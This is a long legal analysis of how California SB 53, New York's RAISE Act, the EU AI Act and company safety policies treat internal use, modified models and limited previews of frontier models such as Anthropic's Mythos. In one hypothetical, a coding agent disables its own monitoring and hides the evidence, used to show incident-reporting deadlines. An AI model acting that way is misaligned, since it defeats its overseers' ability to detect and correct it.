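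The objection starts from Article 2(1)(a), which mentions "putting into service" for systems but only "placing on the market" for models. Pistillo replies that the legislators may have seen no need to use both terms for models, because the integration rule in the recital already covers a model inside a company's own system. He adds that excluding internal models would have the strange result that the Act covered in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. That second point isn't decisive because, as Pistillo acknowledges, some commentators see the duties for models as a lighter version of those for systems, so the legislators may have wanted lighter treatment. The reply from the recital is stronger, but it works only if the recital explains the articles without adding to them. That is easier to accept for a public chatbot than for a tool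 that no outsider can use.

Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market, and a model that does AI research for its developer seems to fit that exclusion. The opposing argument is that, under the integration rule, the exclusion ends when staff in the Union start using the system. Each side assumes its own answer to the main question, whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Other provisions give some support for covering such models. Pistillo reads the similar exemption in Article 2(8) as protecting research on a model before the company uses it, not research that the model carries out afterwards. Under Recital 25, systems used to conduct research remain subject to the Act unless the company built and put them into service solely for scientific research.

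The best argument against coverage comes from Recital 97 itself. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exemption overrides the integration rule. A model that tidies up meeting notes probably meets both conditions. One that screens job applicants affects their rights, and one that runs part of a customer service may be essential to that service. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, reproduced by Freshfields, include using it for internal processes. That example covers cases that fail either condition.

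AI research is harder to classify because the company can keep selling its existing products without it, but may need it for its next product.

The next sentence of the recital may settle this for the largest models. It states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this comes directly after the exemption, it most naturally means that the exemption doesn't apply to them. "Relevant" could instead refer only to obligations that already apply for some other reason, but then the sentence would add almost nothing. "Always" can't be literal, since the Act doesn't cover a model that a company uses only in Texas, but that shows only that the sentence has a geographical limit.

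Pistillo also considers whether "placing on the market" might include supplying a model for use in the provider's own business, an interpretation that doesn't need the integration rule. He finds support in the EU regulation on products linked to deforestation, which defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. But he has doubts about this interpretation, because it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. It also conflicts with the Blue Guide's rule that a supply needs at least two people, though the Commission's example of internal processes is hard to reconcile with that rule too.

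Covering internal use would also require a company to publish a summary of the training content for a model it hadn't announced. Legislators probably didn't intend this, though they may not have thought about secret models.

The EU AI Act probably covers a model with systemic risk once staff in the Union use it through an in-house system. The case for covering a smaller model that does office work is much weaker. The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on either question, and Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use.

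The Code of Practice partly covers internal use by companies that have signed it. Its definition of "use" includes the signatory's own use, and a Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If the company later releases the model, the AI Office would therefore learn about earlier internal use, though perhaps months after it began.

### Gaps in all the regimes

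Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws, the EU rules and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, and found the same three gaps in each. They are partly unclear about when internal use is covered. The rules assume a product that changes in distinct versions, but a company can alter an internal model every day. Regulators also mostly know only what companies tell them, because an internal model has no customers or outside researchers to report problems.

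| Regime | Coverage of internal use | Keeping up with changes | What the regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Explicit, but "extensively" is undefined | Summaries every three months; the company decides which changes matter | Summaries without the underlying data; incidents; whistleblower reports |
| New York | The same, for models with a link to the state | The same | Summaries and incidents; a register of developers, but not of their internal models |
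| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covered through own use and integration, except for purely scientific research | A new assessment after a material change, as judged by the provider | Safety frameworks and serious incidents; detailed Model Reports only on placing on the market |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers must take part, but the ban applies only to release | Yearly plan updates to Congress; deployment treated as a single event | Code, data and weights on request, if the government knows whom to ask |

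The second gap arises because companies can keep changing internal models after assessing them. A company could assess a model in January, then spend February fine-tuning it on its own code and connecting it to new tools. Each change might be too small to require a new assessment under the company's criteria, yet by March the model could be considerably more capable. Quarterly summaries help only if the company assesses the model again.

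New York's register lists the companies involved but not their internal models. The Senate bill would let the government demand a model's weights, which is a much stronger power than any in the state laws, but the government couldn't use it on a model it didn't know existed.

Kwon and Casper's account of the EU rules is inconsistent. They accept that integrating a model into an in-house system probably places it on the market, but they also conclude that regulators won't receive a Model Report on a purely internal model, because the report is due only when a model is placed on the market. If integration counts as placing on the market, the report should be due, and the AI Office would get much more detail from signatories than California or New York does. If it doesn't count, the Office would have only the company's general framework and any incident reports.

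### An example: a model that does AI research

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and finishes testing it in January 2027. From 1 February, 300 engineers use it to design the next model, through an in-house coding agent that can read the company's code and launch experiments. Forty of the engineers work in Dublin and five in Manhattan. No customer gets access until 2 August.

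Under California law, the company deploys the model on 2 August and must publish its transparency report by then. But it already had duties in February. On any sensible reading, 300 engineers who depend on a model for their research are using it "extensively", so the company should have reviewed its safeguards before they started, as its framework describes. If it sends summaries of its assessments at the end of each quarter, the Office of Emergency Services should receive one in March and another in June, provided there are assessments to summarise. The public sees only the general framework until August.

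In April, the company discovers that the agent has been disabling its own monitoring and hiding the evidence. If this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the company has 15 days to report it in California. The model is probably also operating "in part" in New York because of the five engineers in Manhattan, and the company has 72 hours to report there.

In the EU, the relevant date could be 1 February. The company supplies the forty engineers in Dublin with a system for its own use that day, which places the model on the market under the integration rule. The exemption for scientific research is unlikely to apply, because the company built the model for general use and the research is meant to produce its next product. The exemption for purely internal processes might have applied to a smaller model, but this one is far above the threshold for systemic risk. If the Dublin engineers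 connect to servers in Oregon, there is some doubt about where the use takes place. Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union", but use by staff physically in Dublin is the most natural case.

If the company plans to sell the model in Europe in August, its duties on systemic risk apply during the internal period anyway, so the dispute mainly affects whether the technical documentation and the public summary of training content are due in February or August. If the company never plans to sell the model in Europe, the outcome of the dispute determines whether it has any duties there as a model provider.

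The company could avoid most of this uncertainty by not giving the Dublin engineers access. If those engineers received only the agent's output, the rules for systems might still apply, but it would be much harder to argue that the company had placed the model on the Union market. For a company that wants to keep a model secret, withholding forty accounts would be far easier than publishing a summary of its training data. The other 260 engineers would still use the agent, and it would be just as able to disable its monitoring.

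## New model, modified version or the same model

Developers change their models constantly, and most changes don't require a new report under any of the laws. In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In the EU, a provider places a model on the market once, however much it trains the model afterwards. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic considers how capable the model is, and OpenAI also considers the conditions under which people use it.

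### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

Neither California nor New York defines "substantially modified". Training a model for three more months and doubling its success at hacking would surely count, while correcting how it formats dates would not. Between those extremes, the states let the developer set the test. Under section 22757.12(a)(6) in AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

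SB 53 also requires a company to comply with its own framework, so the company is bound by the test it wrote. A company that promises a new report whenever a model gains ten points on its hacking tests breaks the law if it ignores an eleven-point gain. A promise to use its judgment is very hard to break. A company could also loosen its test and release an updated model without a report, because SB 53 allows 30 days to publish the changed framework and a justification.

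Frontier developers below the revenue threshold owe these reports too, but without a framework they needn't publish any test.

These tests appear in the compliance documents that Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate from their best-known safety policies. The industry is comfortable enough with this wording. In its proposal for a transparency law, Anthropic wanted developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified".

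The statutes also don't specify which earlier version a developer should compare a new one with, and the choice can decide whether it must write a new report. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which all predate the law, on an index that Anthropic builds from many capability tests. Suppose a company's framework defined a substantial gain as eight points or more. If the company compared each model with the one just before, the gains would be three and seven points, and neither would require a new report. If it compared each model with the last one it had reported on, the ten-point gain from 3.5 to 3.7 would require one. The second method is better, because under the first a developer can make a large total gain through small ones without writing a new report. New York's new office could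 require the second method by rule, while California would probably need to amend its statute.

### One model for life in the EU

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. The provider updates its documents and risk assessments but doesn't place the model on the market again.

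The three Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they all came from one pretraining run. If they did, they would be one model under the guidelines despite the ten-point gain. Even a small, weak model is new if it is pretrained from scratch, and its provider owes a full set of documents on the day the model reaches the market.

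The rule may also give newer versions the extra time that the Act allows for older models. If a provider put a model on the market in July 2025, then trained it further and released a much stronger version in 2026, the two are one model on a literal reading, and the provider has until August 2027 to comply for both. The Commission may not have intended this, and a provider that relied on it for its best model would be taking a risk.

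The Code of Practice makes up for much of this. Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools or more computing power per answer that materially change what the model can do, as well as material changes in how people use it and serious incidents. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing about the model has changed.

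METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53, accordingly has a separate heading for updates.

The Code's test is better than California's in one way, because it depends on whether the old safety argument still holds rather than on how much the model has changed, and a small change can break that argument. However, developers send the Code's update to the AI Office, while they publish California's report on a public website.

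### Firms that modify somebody else's model

The life-cycle rule covers work that the provider does itself or has others do on its behalf. Under the guidelines' indicative test, an unrelated firm that trains the model further becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large model uses far less. A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including any new training data, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original is a systemic-risk model.

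Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so the firm often won't know the figure for the original. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations when the original is a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

A firm can therefore face a much lower limit if it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, for example because the developer hasn't disclosed it. If the original took 9 × 10^25 operations, a firm that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, nine times as much as a firm that doesn't.

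California handles the same situation differently. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations on the model, and other people's training doesn't seem to count towards that total. Suppose a firm downloads a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own. The EU would treat the firm as a provider, since it has added far more than a third of the original compute. In California, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 arguably makes the result a frontier model, but neither the original developer nor the firm has used enough on its own to be a frontier developer, so nobody would owe a transparency report for it.

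### What the companies count as a new event

Anthropic's "significantly more capable" test for a separate public analysis compares a new model with those whose risks the company has already analysed in public, not with the last release. Small improvements therefore add up, which avoids the problem with the Sonnet scores. But the policy accepts an analysis in a system card, and Anthropic usually publishes a system card with a new model. If each card analyses the relevant risks, it resets the baseline for the next comparison, and a long series of modest improvements may never trigger the separate analysis. This is less worrying because the public would still have the cards.

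Anthropic tracks changes to safeguards as well as capability. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company promises either to keep its practice in line with that description or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. Under that promise, it would disclose a weakening of the filters even on an unchanged model, though perhaps months later.

Before a deployment, OpenAI has to determine whether its existing reports still reasonably apply. This test covers changes to the safeguards or the users as well as changes to the model.

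The table shows how the tests treat five common changes to a model that already has at least some outside users.

| Change | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor further training | No report, unless the developer's own test calls the change substantial | Same model, updated documentation | Nothing separate | Nothing, if the old reports still apply |
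| Further training with a large gain in ability | New report | Same model, but signatories update the Model Report first | Separate analysis, unless a system card already has one | New tests, if the gain could reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
| Same weights, weaker safeguards | Probably no report | Same model; signatories update the Model Report if the safety case suffers | Mention in a later Risk Report | New assessment, if the old reports no longer apply |
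| Limited release opened to everyone | No new report | No new placement; signatories update the Model Report if use changes materially | Possibly the first public deployment, so a separate analysis may be due | New assessment, if the old reports no longer apply |
| Replacement by a newly pretrained model | New report, if the model is above 10^26 operations | New placement | Separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable | New assessment, if it could plausibly reach a threshold |

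The fourth row matters most for previews. Suppose a developer sells access to a model to forty companies in June and opens the same model to everyone in July. If the June sales were a deployment, the transparency report was due then, and the July release involves neither a new model nor a modified one. SB 53 doesn't require developers to update old transparency reports, so the June version can stay on the website even if it describes a product for forty vetted companies. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives the developer some reason to correct it.

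The result is similar in the EU. Releasing the model to the July customers is a further "making available", and under the Code a signatory need only consider whether the change in use is material. Going from forty companies to several million people surely is material, at least for a model whose safety case relied on vetting customers.

Under Anthropic's framework, a preview for forty companies probably isn't a public deployment, so the July release could be the first. But if Anthropic published a full system card in June, it has already analysed the model's risks and doesn't have to do anything more until the next Risk Report. OpenAI's rule fits this case best. A Safeguards Report that relied on knowing every customer would no longer apply once anyone could sign up, so OpenAI would have to redo it before July.

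Developers also tend to keep training a model during its preview. If the July version differs from the June one, the developer has to decide whether the difference is substantial, and has a commercial reason to decide it isn't.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released two products built on one underlying model. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mythos customers can do things that Fable customers can't.

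SB 53 is better read as treating a model with filters and the same model without them as one model, though this isn't completely certain. The law defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", and one could argue that a system with filters is different from a system without them. But a frontier model is a foundation model trained with a certain amount of computing power, and adding or removing a filter doesn't change that amount. The definition of deploy also mentions combining a model with "other software", and a filter that runs alongside the model fits that description well.

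Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on the same day, so a single system card could serve as the report for both. It would need to cover both sets of conditions, because a report that described only Fable's restrictions and safeguards would mislead a reader about Mythos. If a company instead released the guarded product first and the unguarded one three months later, on this reading it would not need a new report for the riskier product, because the weights would be the same. If it removed the safeguards by training the model further, it would have a modified version, and it would use its own test to decide whether the modification was substantial.

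In the EU, the versions count as one model, which Anthropic places on the market once. The Code of Practice requires the Model Report to describe the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ.

Under Anthropic's policy, Mythos isn't "significantly more capable" than Fable, since the underlying model is the same. The policy's list of protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons already includes "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" (the filters that screen requests and answers), so the exemption counts as part of the safeguards. Under OpenAI's wording, a product like Mythos would be a separate set of deployment conditions, and it would need its own Safeguards Report if the first one didn't cover it. OpenAI's approach seems safer here, because the public's protection from misuse of the unfiltered product depends on how strong the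 vetting is, and somebody should have to examine that before the release.

It is also unclear whether Fable 5.2 is a new model or a version of Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. In a discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If he is right, the two count as one model under EU law, placed on the market in June, and Anthropic had to update its documents in November rather than produce a new set. In California, Anthropic would have had to apply its own test of substantial modification, unless it published a report anyway.

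### Frontier models below the threshold

All of this assumes that the model is legally a frontier model, and many of the best models may not be. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used "considerably less", and Radar Digital reports that he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

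SB 53's count covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first run, so whether the figure can be compared with it depends on what the figure includes. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same statement on X, and backslashN reports a clarification there that the figure includes reinforcement learning and all other training after pretraining. That removes the biggest possible difference between the two counts.

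A smaller difference may remain in how Anthropic and the state count computing power. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, paraphrases McCandlish as referring to the computing power for a single training run. If Anthropic counted each run separately, a model it made by further training an earlier one could be under the threshold by Anthropic's count but over it by the state's.

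Suppose a company pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning before release. At 9 × 10^25, it isn't a frontier model, so the company can release it in California without a transparency report. Six months later, the company adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations and releases version 1.1. The total is now 1.05 × 10^26, so version 1.1 is a frontier model, and it counts as a new one because the earlier version wasn't a frontier model. The company must publish a transparency report even if version 1.1 is only slightly better.

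Most of the state duties don't apply to the Claude models below the threshold. Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" leaves room for several. But the transparency report, the safety framework and the confidential summaries of internal use are required only for frontier models. If a smaller model deceives its developer or helps cause a disaster, SB 53 encourages the developer to report the incident but doesn't require it. The public may notice no difference with Anthropic, which publishes system cards for its models anyway, but a company that wanted to publish less could stay just below the threshold.

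SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nesov thinks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may well be above that threshold. He supposes that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that training methods developed since need about a third as much computing power. Both numbers are guesses, but if they are right, a developer could now match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, so a model as strong as one of the best of mid-2026 could fall outside the law.

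Kaplan's statement covers only released models. His charts also include three internal Claude models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model is a marked advance on Fable 5.2. If any of the three is below 10^26 operations, the state rules on internal use don't cover it either, even if Anthropic's whole research staff depends on it.

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so a Claude model can be well below California's threshold of 10^26 and still above the EU's. Kaplan gives only an upper limit, and "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 6 × 10^25 or 6 × 10^24. The same model could also have a higher total under the AI Act than under SB 53, because Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computing power used to generate synthetic training data (text that another model writes for the new one to learn from), which SB 53 doesn't mention.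 The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify that, whereas no California agency can add an individual model to the state's list of covered models. Most of the 2026 Claude models are probably still above the EU threshold, but better algorithms will lower their totals under the EU's count too.

The legal thresholds in both jurisdictions count both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a developer gains nothing by moving work from one to the other. In a related debate in November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan replied that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

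California's first yearly review of the definition of "frontier model" is due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computing power does well on the first two, since developers plan it before training starts. Outside verification looks harder, because Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training had typically been too high, even though Claude models are among the most closely watched.

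California could also adopt standards that apply to models below SB 53's computing threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented recommendations in November for baseline standards that every AI company must follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted them without a computing threshold, a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be covered. For now they are only recommendations, and SB 53's threshold is still 10^26 operations.

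## Previews and limited releases: which regime captures which

Limiting a release to a few chosen users rarely keeps it outside the California and New York definition of "deploy", because one outside user is enough to meet that definition. A limited release falls outside the EU AI Act more often, since the chosen users may all be outside the EU. The hardest disputes concern outsiders who test a model and also use it for their own work.

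The answers for California and New York assume that training the model took more than 10^26 operations, which developers seldom confirm. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the New York answers describe how the Act would treat the same release after that date.

### Testers before release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, on 7 April 2026. It had already given the model to outside groups, including government organisations, so they could test its abilities in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and escaping human control. Anthropic used the results in its risk assessment, according to its *System Card* (2026). The outside reviewers included Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, and a clinical psychiatrist.

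Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its results within six days of the announcement, according to Farrell (2026) in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

None of this testing counts as deployment under California or New York law, because its purpose was to evaluate the model. It doesn't matter that one of the testers was a government institute or that it published its findings. The exclusion would have been much harder to claim if the institute had used the model to find and fix flaws in the British government's own networks.

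The EU AI Act has no matching exclusion for models, so a developer has to argue that a tester is providing it with a service. This question arises for tests by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but not for tests in London. ENISA gained access to a later version, Mythos 5, and was testing it in September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). If ENISA only measures what the model can do, Anthropic probably hasn't supplied the model for use. The argument is weaker if ENISA also uses it to search EU institutions' software for flaws.

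Companies and researchers mostly don't regard testing as a release. Pistillo quotes a definition of internal models as systems open only to employees "and perhaps to a few external experts". Meta's definition of internal deployment doesn't allow for external experts.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the general public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and instead gave access to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain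 critical software also got access.

The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Participants could use the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud services. One of these, Google Cloud, listed it as a "Private Preview" for a select group of customers.

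All eleven launch partners are American. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page.

Anthropic published the system card on the day of the announcement, the first time it had published one for a model that it wasn't making generally available. The card covers tests under the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic's compliance document for SB 53. This suggests that Anthropic treated the model as a frontier model under that law, but it doesn't prove that the training used more than 10^26 operations.

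If it did, Anthropic had deployed the model under California's definition by 7 April. The partners were running the model on their own software, and the free credits don't change whether that counts as deployment. The system card could serve as the transparency report.

The weeks before the announcement are harder to classify. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Its own staff had it from 24 February, so partners had it for at most 42 days before the announcement. If that early access was deployment, the report was due when the first partner received the model and Anthropic published it weeks late, but if the access was mainly for evaluation, Anthropic was on time.

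### When partners both test a model and use it

Anthropic could reasonably argue that its early partners were testers. Its risk update for the model describes a "limited-release research preview". The partners reported their findings, which the company planned to use in designing safeguards for later models.

Running a model that finds software flaws can also be a test and useful work at the same time. Anthropic can't learn how well the model finds flaws in Cisco's code without someone running it on that code, and each flaw it finds is both evidence of the model's ability and something Cisco can fix. If the developer's purpose is the deciding factor, and Anthropic mostly wanted the test results, the exclusion applies.

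A policy argument supports the same side. Attackers would have learned from a public report in early March that such a model existed, before the partners had fixed much. SB 53 lets a developer redact details to protect cybersecurity or public safety but not skip the report, and even a heavily redacted report reveals that the model exists. A court that wanted defenders to get early warning would have a reason to read the exclusion broadly.

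The evidence that partners got access to use the model, rather than to evaluate it, is stronger. Anthropic said Glasswing was an attempt to use the model's abilities for defence. Partners would get access "to find and fix vulnerabilities or weaknesses in their foundational systems", which is the partners' own work. Anthropic also didn't need their help to learn what the model could do, because its own staff had used it to find thousands of unknown flaws in a few weeks, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

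The scale of the credits also suggests that the organisations were using the model rather than evaluating it. The $100 million averages about $2 million for each of some 50 organisations, far more than most evaluations cost. (The credits covered the period after the announcement too, so they are weaker evidence about the early weeks.) Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, the flaws fixed and the improvements made. That report would mostly be about software security, not the model itself.

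The exclusion's wording is also a problem for Anthropic because it covers only access for developing or evaluating "the frontier model", meaning the one the partner receives. Anthropic planned to try out its new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, a different and less dangerous one, so lessons for that model aren't an evaluation of Mythos Preview.

Two hypothetical questions help to separate the purposes:

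- Would the developer still have given access if the partner could send nothing back?
- Would it still have given access if the partner couldn't use the results?

For Glasswing, the answers seem to be yes and no. The partners' software would be safer even if Anthropic heard nothing back, but the programme would have been pointless if the partners had found flaws and left them unfixed. For a biosecurity firm that probes a model for weapons knowledge, the answers are reversed. Some contracts will give the same answer to both questions, and the questions don't resolve those cases. For example, a developer might give a bank a month's free use in return for fifty hours of structured testing, and care about both equally.

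The exclusion also seems to apply to each recipient separately, since the definition refers to making a model available to "a third party". Anthropic would therefore have deployed the model if even one partner with early access fell outside the exclusion. A partner that spent its first week checking whether the model worked on its code at all might qualify, but one that was already repairing its products wouldn't.

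So the early access was probably deployment, and the report was probably late, though a court could disagree. A rule from New York's new office could remove much of the doubt for the RAISE Act. It might, for example, presume, unless the developer shows otherwise, that access is for use once the recipient may keep the results for its own business. Such a rule would also cover some real tests, but the developer would only have to report earlier.

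### Whether a few chosen partners are a market

Under the EU AI Act, a company can put a model on the market without offering it openly, and a single customer can be enough. A release limited to fifty hand-picked organisations can therefore count, even though it wouldn't in ordinary speech.

Anthropic's selection of partners therefore doesn't exempt the release from the Act. The free credits don't either, because the supply can be free, and Anthropic had already set the price it would charge afterwards. Whether the Act applies depends on whether anyone was using the model in the Union.

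Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reported on 17 April that the cybersecurity models weren't yet available in the EU, so apparently no recipients were supposed to be there. But several launch partners have engineers in the EU. If a bank's staff in Dublin ran the model under their American employer's contract, Anthropic had arguably supplied it for use in the Union, unless the contract ruled that out. Access later expanded to more than fifteen countries, so some recipients were probably in the Union.

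The law firm CMS suggests in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably also rely on the EU AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks this exception likely doesn't apply to Glasswing. That is plausible, because the exception concerns AI systems rather than models. The exemption itself is a worse fit, because the partners were using the model to secure software that millions of people use, and research on the model was at most a by-product.

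CMS also asks whether the Act would apply to a model that its developer blocks in the EU but that somebody uses to attack software there. The rule on output used in the Union covers systems, not models, so it would at most let the Commission reach the system and whoever provides or uses it. It wouldn't impose the systemic-risk duties.

Even so, those duties may have applied in April. Farrell argues that the Act covers a model from the start of its training if the developer plans to bring it to the EU. Anthropic didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted its users to eventually be able to deploy models of that class at scale. If Anthropic later sold a further-trained version of Mythos Preview in Europe, the Commission would count both versions as one model.

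The Commission went somewhat further in public when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 17 April that Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code of Practice, had to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". This makes sense for a model whose release is undecided, but it would be hard to defend if the developer had firmly decided to keep the model out of Europe, because the Code is a way of complying with the Act and can't widen the Act's scope. His statement, as Reuters reported it, doesn't settle whether Glasswing placed the model on the market.

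### Mythos Preview under Anthropic's own policy

On 7 April, Anthropic published the discussion of Mythos Preview's risks that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires when it "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model. People argued online about whether it should have done so earlier, because the policy doesn't define public deployment.

*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that the launch partners' early access was already a public deployment. It reasons that if access for 40 further organisations counted, access for companies whose software runs much of the internet must count too. One reply held that "public" naturally means that members of the public can get the model, which they could not.

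The best evidence for the post's view is Anthropic's own system card, which gives the policy's rule as the reason for publishing the discussion and says that Mythos Preview met the test of being significantly more capable. But the card changes the rule slightly, from publicly deploying a model to cases where "we release" one. Anthropic may have treated a limited release as public, or it may have paraphrased carelessly. The reply's reading is closer to ordinary English, but it leaves the policy without any rule for access that is neither internal nor general, which is odd given that Anthropic created Glasswing.

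The policy has a separate 30-day deadline for internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks. According to the post, Anthropic met this deadline only if, by 8 March, it had not judged the risks to be significantly greater, and it is unclear whether it had. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Anthropic (2026) describes a May change that refined how it handles updates on individual models between its regular risk reports. Version 3.4, from July, still doesn't define "publicly deployed".

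### Paid access for vetted researchers

Glasswing has since become something close to an ordinary product with an application process. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. They get access to models such as Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 with fewer of the filters that block cybersecurity requests. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Life scientists have a separate verification programme.

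Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. It published a system card covering Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model.

Under California and New York law, Anthropic has clearly deployed the model, because customers pay to use it for their own work. Vetting those customers first doesn't change that. The answer is also clear in the EU, because Fable 5.2 is on general sale and the two versions count as one model. Under Anthropic's policy, the system card covers both versions.

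OpenAI offers similar access to its cybersecurity models. Farrell reports that in April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, for a much less restricted release. OpenAI shared that model's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office, businesses and governments under an EU Cyber Action Plan, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, a reposted news report.

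The AI Office may have received its copy for evaluation, but the businesses almost certainly received theirs for other purposes, so OpenAI supplied the model on the Union market and, if the model is large enough, deployed it under state law. The release also counts as an external deployment under OpenAI's own framework, which may call for a new Safeguards Report if the Cyber version is a less filtered form of a model OpenAI already sells.

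### Releases withheld from the EU

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with added safeguards, and Mythos 5 as the version for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic would deploy Mythos 5 to people who already had Mythos Preview, in collaboration with the U.S. government.

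Three days later, the U.S. government ordered both versions offline worldwide because of a claimed jailbreak (a way around the safeguards), according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access to the older preview, but ENISA was cut off, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

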